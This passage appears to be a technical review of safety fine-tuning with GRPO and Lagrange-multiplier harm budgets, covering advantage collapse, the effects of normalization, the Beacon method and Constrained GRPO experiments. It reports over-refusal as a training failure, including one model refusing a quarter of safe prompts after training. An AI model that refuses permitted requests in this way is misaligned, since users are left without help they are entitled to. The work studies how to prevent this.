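The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model answers safely only 1% of the time also gives a mixed group of eight in 7.7% of cases. The missing safety signal does little harm when every response is safe, but it leaves the model uncorrected when every response is unsafe and correction is most needed.

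The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A model that is 99% safe on average might give an unsafe answer to any prompt 1% of the time, or might always fail on one prompt in a hundred. In the second case, no groups are mixed. Differences between prompts can only reduce the share of mixed groups, so 7.7% is an upper limit for a model with 99% average safety and groups of eight.

Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO with a yes-or-no safety reward to harmful prompts and found that half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. Every response in such a group gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. The same happens in mathematics training when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured collapse rates of 28% to 45% in mathematics training. Across 245 training configurations,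 the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy.

He and colleagues' remedy is to add invented rewards to a uniform group before computing its mean and standard deviation. In a group of wrong answers, the invented rewards are slightly above zero, so every real answer falls below the mean and gets a negative advantage. This cut the collapse rate to 11–18% and improved accuracy by 4–6 percentage points.

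Chen and colleagues also describe what they call unsafe diversification, in which unsafe answers persist and become more varied. Their version of GRPO includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many responses, along with the usual KL penalty. When all advantages are zero, only these two terms remain. If every response within the model's reach is unsafe, the best policy is then proportional to

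(reference probability)^α, where α = (KL weight) / (KL weight + entropy weight)

Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is 0.5. If the reference model gives two unsafe answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The model gives the less common unsafe answer more often but is no safer. This effect depends on the entropy bonus, which Shao and colleagues' original GRPO objective doesn't include. The loss of signal in uniform groups happens with or without the bonus.

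### Plain GRPO on reasoning models

Chen and colleagues compared plain GRPO with their own method, Beacon, on four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Two were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and two were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The first three benchmarks below use harmful prompts, and their figures are the percentage of responses that were harmful. XSTest uses safe prompts, and its figures are the percentage that the model refused.

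| Model and training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, initial | 38.21 | 8.31 | 43.00 | 0.80 |
| GRPO | 32.56 | 31.95 | 34.45 | 0.80 |
| Beacon | 3.16 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, initial | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 |
| GRPO | 27.74 | 2.24 | 30.10 | 2.00 |
| Beacon | 3.99 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, initial | 56.98 | 63.58 | 53.15 | 1.20 |
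| GRPO | 31.89 | 23.96 | 36.50 | 6.40 |
| Beacon | 30.90 | 16.93 | 16.80 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, initial | 52.33 | 53.99 | 49.70 | 0.40 |
| GRPO | 18.77 | 7.70 | 12.40 | 25.60 |
| Beacon | 20.93 | 0.64 | 3.10 | 0.40 |

On the Qwen3 models, GRPO reduced harm on HarmBench and WildJailbreak by only 6 to 9 percentage points. On StrongREJECT, it made the 4B model almost four times as likely to give a harmful answer. The distilled models improved much more, but the 8B version's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%, and its average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell from 67.68% to 63.33%.

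Chen and colleagues' main safety figure averages all four columns. For the 8B distilled model, GRPO lowered this average from 39.10% to 16.12%, even though the trained model refused one safe prompt in four. A developer who cares about both harmful answers and refusals of safe prompts has to track them separately.

### Beacon's remedy

Beacon changes GRPO in four ways:

- **Filtering responses.** It ranks the eight responses by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. It then trains on the three pairs with the largest gaps.
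- **Safe examples.** For each harmful prompt, it also trains the model to reproduce a safe reference response, including the reasoning.
- **Different rewards for harmful and benign prompts.** On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score. On benign prompts, it is either the safety score or the average of safety, usefulness and honesty, whichever is lower. A refusal that scores 1 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 0.5 for honesty therefore earns only 0.5.
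- **An extra KL penalty on benign prompts.** This keeps the model close to its original behavior there.

The safe examples are the part that deals directly with all-unsafe groups, because they show the model a response it isn't producing by itself. They come from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which gets a model to write its own refusals by adding an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. *ThinkSafe* keeps only the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and the model then trains on these without the added instruction.

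Beacon had the lowest average error on all four models. On Qwen3-8B, its error was 1.88%, compared with 15.52% for GRPO and 16.10% for GDPO. Two other methods designed to prevent collapsed advantages also did slightly worse than GRPO, so restoring some signal within the group doesn't seem to be enough.

Much of the gain on the Qwen3 models probably comes from the safe examples. ThinkSafe, which uses only supervised training, reached 4.50% on Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues also found that on Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO, with comparable reasoning, in about a seventh of the time. The other parts of Beacon matter on the 8B distilled model, however, where ThinkSafe's average error was 19.09% and Beacon's was 6.27%. Beacon was still slightly worse than plain GRPO on HarmBench for that model.

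The safe examples also increased over-refusal. Qwen3-8B trained using GRPO with filtering refused 10.2% of XSTest prompts, and adding the examples raised this to 14.4%. Adding the separate rewards and the benign KL penalty as well lowered it to 1.2%.

Beacon fixes the weights on the safe examples and on the benign KL penalty both at 1, and uses no harm budget or Lagrange multiplier. Its low error rates result from those settings, so an operator who wanted a different balance would have to change the settings and retrain.

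### A larger penalty on all-unsafe prompts

None of these experiments used an adaptive multiplier. When every sampled response to a prompt is unsafe, a multiplier on a yes-or-no cost has no effect on the advantages, even if the responses earn different rewards. Each response has a cost of 1 and a penalized reward of rᵢ − λ. The group mean also falls by λ, so subtracting it leaves

(rᵢ − λ) − (mean of r − λ) = rᵢ − mean of r

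If every response in a group has the same cost, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the multiplier, and the standard deviation doesn't depend on it either. Normalizing each objective separately gives the same result, because each cost minus the group's average cost is zero.

A group of equally harmful responses can still affect training if they differ in helpfulness. Four such responses with helpfulness rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get the same advantages whether λ is 0 or 100, and training reinforces the most helpful of them.

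The dual update still counts all four violations. Suppose the model always fails on 20% of prompts and is almost always safe on the rest. With a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.5, λ rises by about 0.05 per batch, or 5 over a hundred batches, but this doesn't directly affect the prompts that cause the increase. The larger penalty acts only on mixed groups, where it gives safety more weight relative to helpfulness. If the scorer sometimes marks legitimate answers as harmful, this could increase over-refusal.

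A graded cost avoids the exact cancellation because λ then multiplies the differences between more and less harmful answers. It can still reinforce an unsafe answer for being less harmful than the others. A penalty applied after normalization, like Song and colleagues' veto, also avoids the cancellation, and it discourages every response in an all-unsafe group. If training on other prompts makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests, it may eventually sample a safe response to a prompt on which it used to fail every time, and λ would then affect training on that prompt.

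## What normalizing within a group does to a multiplier

When the responses in a group differ in cost, λ remains after GRPO subtracts the group mean, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also depends on λ. Small groups are enough to show the effects of this division. The standard deviations below are calculated with G as the divisor.

### Cancellation

Suppose a scorer gives each response to a harmful prompt a probability p of being harmful. If the reward on such prompts is simply safety, 1 − p, and the penalty is λp, the total is

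1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p

Take four responses with p = 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. At λ = 0 the totals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.32. At λ = 3 they are −2.2, −1.4, 0.2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1.26. Each total is now four times as far from the mean, but the standard deviation is also four times as large. The advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26 in both cases. In general, with σ_p for the standard deviation of p,

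Aᵢ = −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − mean of p) / ((1 + λ)σ_p) = −(pᵢ − mean of p) / σ_p

Han, who derives this cancellation, also saw it in training, where λ kept climbing without lowering harm.

The cancellation is exact only when the reward and the cost use the same number. Han's method corrects the scorer's probabilities before using them in the penalty, but uses the raw ones in the reward. If the corrected value were p², for example, the four advantages would move toward −1.46, −0.38, 0.85 and 1.00 as λ grew. The multiplier would change how GRPO divides the reinforcement among the four responses, but it still couldn't increase the total, because standardized advantages always have a mean square of 1.

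### The shared denominator

The reward usually measures something other than safety, such as helpfulness. The next example has one response for each combination of reward and cost, with rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and costs of 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Helpful and safe | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
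| Unhelpful and harmful | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.26 |
| Unhelpful and safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Tripling λ makes the worst response's advantage slightly less negative. It has a larger effect on the gap in advantage between the helpful and unhelpful safe responses, which shrinks from 1.41 to 0.63. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly toward a useful safe answer over a refusal.

To see why, let S = R − λC be the penalized reward, with σ_R, σ_C and σ_S for the standard deviations of reward, cost and penalized reward within the group. Let Z_R and Z_C be the standardized reward and cost. A response's distance from the group mean is

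S − mean of S = σ_R Z_R − λσ_C Z_C

Dividing by σ_S gives the advantage:

A = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) Z_C

The effective weight on the cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S, where

σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ Cov(R, C)

Girgis and colleagues prove the result for any number of constraints and use it to explain why changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and every other constraint.

In the example, reward and cost are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Increasing λ from 1 to 3 raises the effective weight on cost from 0.71 to 0.95 and lowers the weight on reward from 0.71 to 0.32. The cost weight can't exceed 1 here, so further increases in λ act almost entirely by reducing the weight on reward.

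However, the two weights are still in the ratio the Lagrangian requires. At λ = 3 they are 0.95 and 0.32, or 3 to 1. Within one group, dividing by σ_S changes only the size of the update. The division becomes a problem when training averages over many groups, because each group has its own σ_S.

The effect is clearest in groups of two, where normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Suppose one response has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.4, and the other has a reward of 0.5 and no cost. The costlier response gets an advantage of +1 when λ is below 1 and −1 when λ is above 1. HC-RLHF and RAD also use pairs, but they don't divide by the standard deviation, so λ still has a gradual effect.

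Averaging over groups can even change the direction of the update. *GradAlign* (2026) shows this with a model that chooses among three actions and samples two at a time. If the three are equally likely and have penalized rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the true gradient makes the second more likely, because 0.9 is above the average. After normalization, each comparison counts only as a win or a loss. The second action loses to the first as often as it beats the third, so its probability stays the same. This can't happen with a single yes-or-no reward, but that guarantee doesn't cover a penalized reward, which can take four values even when reward and cost are both yes-or-no.

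The distortion can change both the speed of training and where it ends. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* used a reward that encourages varied answers and calculated that normalization would shift the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained Qwen3.5-9B models ended within 0.01 of the predictions.

### The on-off effect

If every response in a group earns the same reward, the penalty is the only source of differences. Then σ_S = λσ_C, and the effective weight on cost is

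λσ_C / (λσ_C) = 1

for any λ above zero. If half the responses are violations, they get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether λ is 0.001 or 10. At λ = 0 all the advantages are zero. A dual update that lowers λ from 3 to 0.1 therefore doesn't relax the penalty in these groups at all, and the next few updates may then switch it off completely.

This is probably partly why a fixed weight of just 0.01 on stepping into lava was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum in Girgis and colleagues' small gridworld.

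A similar switch appears when reward and cost rise together. In the earlier choice between complying (reward 1, cost 1) and refusing (0 for both), the penalized rewards are 1 − λ and 0. In a group split evenly between the two, complying gets an advantage of +1 at λ = 0.99 and −1 at λ = 1.01. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.005 and −0.005.

Implementations usually add a small constant, ε, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. When rewards tie, the effective weight becomes λσ_C / (λσ_C + ε), which rises continuously from zero. But with σ_C = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, it reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.0002 and 0.98 at λ = 0.01, so in practice the weight still jumps almost as soon as λ exceeds zero. With ε = 0.5, the weight would be 0.09 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.75 at λ = 3, but a constant that large mostly undoes the normalization. Davis and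 Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found that increasing ε moves GRPO back toward maximizing the plain probability of a good answer.

### Safety-GRPO, a penalty with no reward

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, propose Safety-GRPO, an algorithm in which every group has this problem. It is designed to keep a model as close as possible to a reference model while holding average costs, such as toxicity, under set limits. The whole reward is −λc, with no helpfulness term, and λ starts at zero and follows the ordinary dual update.

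Mohri and colleagues compute the advantages by dividing by the standard deviation plus ε. With a single constraint this gives

Aᵢ = −λ(cᵢ − mean of c) / (λσ_C + ε) ≈ −(cᵢ − mean of c) / σ_C

Apart from the effect of ε, it matters only whether λ is zero. With several constraints, the ratios between the multipliers also matter, but multiplying them all by ten changes almost nothing.

This conflicts with the theory behind the algorithm, in which λ defines a target distribution by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(−λc) and rescaling. For an answer with c = 1, that factor is 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.05 at λ = 3, so λ should control how strongly training corrects the model. After normalization, both values give the same training signal against the same KL penalty. Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation would restore the effect of λ. The paper's experiments provide no evidence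 on how Safety-GRPO behaves, because they test other algorithms, which train models to give consistent answers.

### Four forms of the advantage

The alternatives differ in what they divide by. Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's mean but divides by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. The third column of the table gives the advantage of the safest response in the cancellation example. The fourth gives the advantage of a safe response when all rewards tie and half the responses in the group violate the constraint.

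| Form | Advantage | Cancellation example, λ = 0 and 3 | Tied rewards, λ = 0.1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward normalization | (S − mean of S) / σ_S | 1.26 and 1.26 | 1 and 1 |
| Unscaled advantages | S − mean of S | 0.40 and 1.60 | 0.05 and 1.50 |
| Batch-level scaling | (S − mean of S) / σ_batch | 1.26 and 1.74 | depends on the batch |
| Per-objective normalization | Z_R − λZ_C | 1.26 and 5.06 | 0.10 and 3.00 |

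The figures for batch-level scaling assume that half the prompts in the batch are benign and that their rewards vary as much as the rewards on the harmful prompts do at λ = 0. In Han's experiments, a budget reduced harm only with unscaled advantages or per-objective normalization.

### Unscaled advantages

Unscaled advantages follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, apart from a constant factor. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, derive this for agents with limited resources. Let sᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of response i. The gradient of the Lagrangian for a fixed λ is the expected value of Sᵢsᵢ. Probabilities always sum to one, so sᵢ averages to zero, and subtracting any number that doesn't depend on response i leaves the expected value unchanged. The group mean does depend on it,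 because Sᵢ makes up 1/G of that mean. Subtracting the mean therefore removes 1/G of the gradient:

E[(Sᵢ − mean of S) sᵢ] = (1 − 1/G) ∇L

With groups of eight, training follows seven eighths of the true gradient for every prompt and every λ. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this. Lamb and colleagues leave out the standard deviation because dividing by it doesn't preserve this gradient.

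They leave out GRPO's division by response length for the same reason. That division gives short responses larger updates per token when the advantage is positive, and long responses smaller ones when it is negative. Since refusals are often short and harmful answers long, dividing by length could favor refusals but penalize each token of a harmful answer less.

The agents in this work have a limit on tokens, tool calls or steps. The constraint caps the share of attempts that exceed the limit, so it restricts overuse rather than harm. One of the methods, Dual, combines a multiplier on exceeding the limit with a fixed penalty on the size of the excess. If every attempt in a group exceeds its limit, the multiplier's term cancels, as in an all-unsafe group, but the fixed penalty still separates small excesses from large ones until every attempt has used at least twice its limit.

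Dual came closest on average to the best method at each limit, although fixed penalties did better on some other measures. All the trained methods used unscaled advantages, so the experiments don't show how much dropping the standard deviation helped.

The division does have a benefit that unscaled advantages give up. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it acts as an adaptive step size, which makes larger updates on prompts where the rewards vary little. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update for yes-or-no scores. If k of the G responses are violations, the standard deviation is

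σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The update moves the model away from the average violating response and toward the average safe one. Its size is proportional to σ with dividing by σ, and to σ² without it. In a group of eight with four violations, σ is 0.50 and σ² is 0.25. With one violation, they are 0.33 and 0.11. Without the division, the update therefore shrinks faster as violations become rare or nearly universal. In a simulation with 6,000 simple prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest ones, where good answers were rare, while the version without the division stalled.

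Unscaled updates also grow with the multiplier. With a reward of 1 − p, a multiplier of 10 makes the update on harmful prompts eleven times as strong, while the KL penalty stays the same. Safe RLHF limits this growth by dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ. Here, that division would make λ cancel again on harmful prompts, and λ would only shrink the advantages on benign ones. Girgis and colleagues require the weights on reward and costs to sum to one. With one constraint and a reward of 1 − p, this rule would also cancel the multiplier on harmful prompts, even under per-objective normalization.

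### Batch-level scaling

Some methods use batch-level scaling for reasons unrelated to multipliers. *C-GRPO* (2026), for example, samples more responses for some prompts than for others and scales across the batch so that large groups don't dominate.

Han objects that, under a harm budget, a larger λ increases the batch's standard deviation and so shrinks the advantages on benign prompts. In the table's example, raising λ from 0 to 3 increases the safest response's advantage on the harmful prompt from 1.26 to 1.74. The best response's advantage on the benign prompt falls from 1.26 to 0.43, although its reward and cost have not changed.

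The harmful prompt still gains four times the weight of the benign one, as it should. Every group in the batch has the same divisor, so scaling preserves the direction of the combined update for reward and cost, but it changes the update's balance against the KL penalty, whose coefficient stays fixed. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes this for a single group's gradient, and it also applies to a whole batch. As λ rises, the KL penalty restrains the model more strongly on benign prompts, while the push against harm soon levels off.

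### What per-objective normalization distorts

Per-objective normalization is common in GRPO with a multiplier. Girgis and colleagues use it, as does *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots. *HIPO* (2026) also computes separate advantages, one for serving the user and one for obeying the developer's standing instructions, and multiplies the second by λ. Because λ is applied after normalization, it neither cancels nor acts as a switch.

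The division still affects the cost itself. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that standardizing a yes-or-no score gives very large values to rare outcomes. If half the responses in a group of eight are violations, each has a standardized cost of 1. A single violation among eight has a standardized cost of

(1 − 0.125) / √(0.125 × 0.875) = 2.65

For one violation in a group of G, the value is √(G − 1), which is about 7.94 in a group of 64. The dual update counts each violation as 1 wherever it occurs.

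Let p now be the probability of a violation on a given prompt. Davis and Recht find that, with large groups and a negligible ε, standardizing makes the policy step follow the gradient of 2 arcsin √p rather than of p. Suppose training can lower p either from 50% to 49% on one prompt or from 1% to zero on another. Both changes reduce the average cost equally, but the arcsine objective falls by 0.02 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so eliminating the rare violation counts ten times as much.

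Small groups limit the distortion, because the standardized cost can't exceed √(G − 1). By the same algebra, with eight responses per group, the gradient on a prompt with very rare violations gets at most about 1.4 times the relative weight of the gradient on a prompt where half the responses are violations. With 64 responses, the limit is about 4 times. Using success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that standardizing in large groups raises the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

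Dividing the reward by its own standard deviation adds another distortion. The amount of reward that offsets one violation becomes λσ_R/σ_C, which varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose λ = 1 and half the responses in a group are violations, so σ_C = 0.5. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, a violating response needs 0.8 more reward to match a safe one. If the responses are about equally helpful, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it needs only 0.1 more. Under the Lagrangian, it would need 1 more in both groups.

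*AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing disordered speech, uses separate normalization with an adaptive multiplier and presents the result as approximately following the Lagrangian's gradient. In its proof, the error comes from sampling, clipping and incomplete policy optimization. Dividing by each group's standard deviations also introduces error, which collecting more samples doesn't remove. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

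Davis and Recht point out that such rescaling doesn't change the best possible policy if the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly. This result doesn't apply when the harm budget is above zero, because some violations remain and the rescaling influences which prompts they occur on and how much helpfulness the model gains from them.

Training can still meet the budget because the dual update compares the unstandardized average cost with d. If λ settles between its limits, the measured cost equals the budget. But the resulting policy may be less helpful than another that meets the same budget. The multiplier also no longer measures how much reward would increase if the budget were loosened, because it now weights cost against reward with each measured in standard deviations.

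## Constrained GRPO: gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues combined per-objective normalization with multipliers that change during training, and called the method Constrained GRPO. They tested it in a small simulated grid, on a driving benchmark and on grade-school arithmetic. The experiments don't involve harmful text, but they show how the two kinds of normalization behave under the same budgets, and two of them include a comparison with PPO.

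### Rates instead of penalty weights

The design comes from research on video games. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained game characters to reach a goal while following rules such as staying out of lava. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven weights to choose from for each rule. With two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that followed the rules and did well at the task. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

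Each rule then gets a yes-or-no cost and a maximum rate. With graded costs, researchers sometimes have to train an unconstrained agent to learn the normal range of costs before they choose a limit. They can choose a maximum rate without this step. A designer can also require a behavior instead of forbidding it, by swapping the zeros and ones. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, a wrong answer counts as a violation, so a budget of 10% requires the model to be right at least 90% of the time.

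### Weights that sum to one

Roy and colleagues showed the danger of a multiplier with no upper limit. They trained an agent under an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and switched to a feasible one only after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed.

Their remedy was to pass the multipliers through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Constrained GRPO does the same. Each constraint k has an adjustable parameter z_k, the reward has its own, and the weights are

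λ_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum covers the reward and every constraint. Exceeding a budget raises that constraint's weight relative to the others. With Z for scores standardized within the group, the advantage is

A = λ_R Z_R − Σ_k λ_k Z_k

With one constraint, if the reward's parameter stays at 0 and λ = exp(z), the two weights are 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), the same weights as in Safe RLHF. The softmax limits the size of the updates because no weight can exceed 1, but it doesn't limit how severe the penalty is relative to the reward. For example, weights of 0.01 and 0.99 make the cost count 99 times as much as the reward.

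A large weight on the costs leaves little weight for the reward. When Roy and colleagues imposed five rules at once, the agent learned to follow them but never learned to reach its goal. They solved this by adding a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While that constraint's weight was larger than the reward's, training used it in place of the reward's weight. The agent then learned the task and met all the limits. A language model that refuses every request resembles the agent that followed the rules but never reached its goal.

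### The sensitivity theorem

The main theoretical result in Girgis and colleagues' paper describes how the policy update changes when training adjusts one constraint's parameter. Let g be the update from one group, before clipping and the KL penalty. Let N_k be the direction that makes violations of constraint k more likely, and let S again be the penalized reward, now with the softmax weights. Under summed-reward normalization, the theorem simplifies to

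∂g/∂z_k = λ_k [ −N_k/σ_S + g × Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S² ]

The first term strengthens the push against cost k, as intended. The second rescales the whole update, including the parts for the reward and the other constraints, by an amount that depends on how cost k varies with the penalized reward in that group. The original formula has another term for the softmax, but it equals zero because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change a standardized sum.

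Under per-objective normalization, σ_S in the first term becomes the standard deviation of cost k alone, and the factor multiplying g becomes −1. Because the weights sum to one, raising one weight still shrinks the rest of the update, but by the same proportion in every group.

Suppose the reward and a single cost are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 0.5. Raising the cost's parameter by 0.1 lowers the reward's weight to about 0.475 and raises the cost's to about 0.525. Under per-objective normalization, the reward's influence falls by 5% and the cost's rises by 5% in every group. Under summed-reward normalization, the same happens in groups where reward and cost vary equally. In a group where the reward varies a tenth as much as the cost, the reward's influence falls by about 9%, while the cost's rises by only 0.1%.

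Girgis's doctoral thesis, *Toward Multi-Agent Data-Driven Interactive Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), gives an example in which the reward has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cost has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. After summed-reward normalization, the effective weights on the standardized scores are about 0.70 for the reward and 0.65 for the cost, so the reward counts slightly more than the cost even though its original weight was less than half as large.

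Whether this is a distortion depends on what the weights are meant to measure. In the original Lagrangian, the weights apply to raw units, so the reward in this example should have slightly more influence than the cost. Per-objective normalization preserves the 3-to-7 ratio only by applying the weights to standardized scores, a departure from the Lagrangian that Girgis and colleagues acknowledge.

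### Lava and battery budgets

The first experiment used a 10 × 10 grid. An agent started in a random place and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and stepping on one was a violation. The agent also had a battery that lost 5% of its charge per step, which the agent could recharge by staying in place. Letting the charge fall below 10% was another violation. Each type of violation had a budget of 1%. Girgis and colleagues trained five agents with each normalization for 512,000 episodes.

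With per-objective normalization, the violation rates rose toward 1% as the weights adjusted, and the results varied less between runs. Summed-reward normalization drove both rates close to zero early in training and kept them there, although the learned weights on the costs were small. The effective weights were larger and much noisier, and those on lava and on reaching the goal switched order after about 150,000 episodes.

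The agents with summed-reward normalization committed very few violations, but leaving the budget unused hurt their performance. In a version with only the lava budget, they were worse at the task. When the battery budget was 10% instead of 1%, they again left it unused and often failed to reach the goal.

Tests with fixed weights separate this effect from the dual update. Girgis and colleagues tried nine lava weights from 0 to 1, with a battery weight of either 0 or 0.1. Under summed-reward normalization, raising the lava weight above 0.01 barely reduced the lava rate further, and adding the battery penalty didn't change it. Under per-objective normalization, the lava rate fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agents reached the goal more often.

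The on-off effect probably explains much of this, since rewards tie whenever all eight attempts in a group reach the goal or all fail. The softmax may also have hurt summed-reward normalization, because a softmax weight always stays above zero, while an ordinary multiplier can fall to exactly zero and switch the penalty off.

### Driving

For the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a vision-language model. It generated a planned path as text from three front camera views. They first trained it to imitate recorded driving, then applied reinforcement learning on about 11,000 scenes, with 16 plans per scene. The reward combined progress, comfort, lane keeping and safety margins. Three constraints set limits of 1% each on at-fault collisions, departures from the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction.

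The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, scores each plan from 0 to 1, and any serious violation reduces the score to zero. Stage 1 uses 450 difficult real scenes. Stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car starts in a bad position or at a bad angle and has to recover.

| Method | Stage 1 score | Off-road, stage 1 | At-fault collisions, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 | Stage 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
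| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 21.1% | 4.7% | 0.836 | 0.444 |
| Best GRPO run with fixed weights | 0.623 | 23.5% | 6.8% | 0.890 | 0.385 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 0.721 | **0.536** |
| Constrained GRPO, summed-reward | 0.743 | 11.3% | 4.5% | 0.868 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, per-objective | **0.774** | 7.2% | 4.3% | 0.796 | 0.516 |

Adjustable weights helped. All four runs with fixed weights scored lower than the model did before reinforcement learning, as did GRPO trained directly on the benchmark score, which gives no credit for progress once a plan breaks a rule.

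Per-objective normalization beat summed-reward normalization by 0.031 in stage 1 and by 0.080 in stage 2. The scores have no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller gap is hard to judge. The car still left the drivable area in 7.2% of stage 1 scenes, far above the 1% budget used in training.

In the driving task, summed-reward normalization enforced the constraints too weakly, whereas in the gridworld it had enforced them too strongly. The weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to 1 and the weight on the reward fell almost to zero, yet the car kept going off-road and its progress score kept rising. With per-objective normalization, the car went off-road less often within about 1,000 steps, and its progress score fell as the weight on progress did.

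The on-off effect can also amplify the reward. If all 16 plans stay on the road, or all leave it, and they also tie on the other constraints, only the reward differs between them. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum then cancels the reward's weight, so the reward has its full effect even at a weight of 0.01. One fixed-weight run fits this explanation. It gave 80% of the weight to the drivable area and 5% to the reward, but with summed-reward normalization the car went off-road in 35.7% of scenes, compared with 21.1% before training. With the same weights and per-objective normalization, it went off-road in 23.5%.

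PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with the same three constraints. It needed a second 3B model as its critic, with a separate output for the reward and for each constraint. It caused the fewest collisions and had the best stage 2 score, but made less progress. Girgis reports the same scores for the GRPO models but leaves out PPO-Lagrangian, and in that comparison Constrained GRPO with per-objective normalization comes first in both stages. The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian shows that training without a critic saved a great deal of computation but may have made the model worse at recovering from unfamiliar situations.

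### Arithmetic

In the third experiment, the only one with a text-only task, Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems also used in the original GRPO work. The reward favored short answers. The constraints required 99% of answers to follow a set format and 99% to be valid integers. They also set a minimum share of correct answers: 75% for the 1.5B model, 90% for the 3B model and 95% for the 7B model.

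The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test problems and the average length in tokens.

| Method | 1.5B (target 75%) | 3B (target 90%) | 7B (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 tokens | 64.2%, 753 tokens | **89.1%**, 328 tokens |
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 77.0%, 330 tokens | 76.8%, 127 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, summed-reward | 64.0%, 247 tokens | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 73.1%, 120 tokens |
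| Constrained GRPO, per-objective | **71.2%**, 293 tokens | **80.2%**, 350 tokens | 88.7%, 257 tokens |

Constrained GRPO with per-objective normalization was more accurate than GDPO at every model size. Both methods standardize each objective separately, but GDPO's weights don't change during training. On the 7B model, GDPO's answers were half as long as Constrained GRPO's, and its accuracy was 12 percentage points lower. The comparison doesn't include a range of fixed weights, so others might have done better. Summed-reward normalization sacrificed even more accuracy to shorten answers on that model. A strong model often gets every answer in a group right, but the answers almost always differ in length, so the length reward would again have acted at full strength.

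PPO-Lagrangian did badly on the two smaller models. On the largest, it did slightly better than Constrained GRPO and gave longer answers. Neither method was consistently better, though Constrained GRPO takes fewer computing resources to train.

Girgis and colleagues report that the models met their targets on the training problems and describe the drop on the test problems as small, but it looks larger relative to the budget. With per-objective normalization, the 3B model got 19.8% of answers wrong with a budget of 10%, and the 7B model got 11.3% wrong with a budget of 5%. A similar gap in a harm budget would mean about twice as many harmful answers as the operator had allowed.

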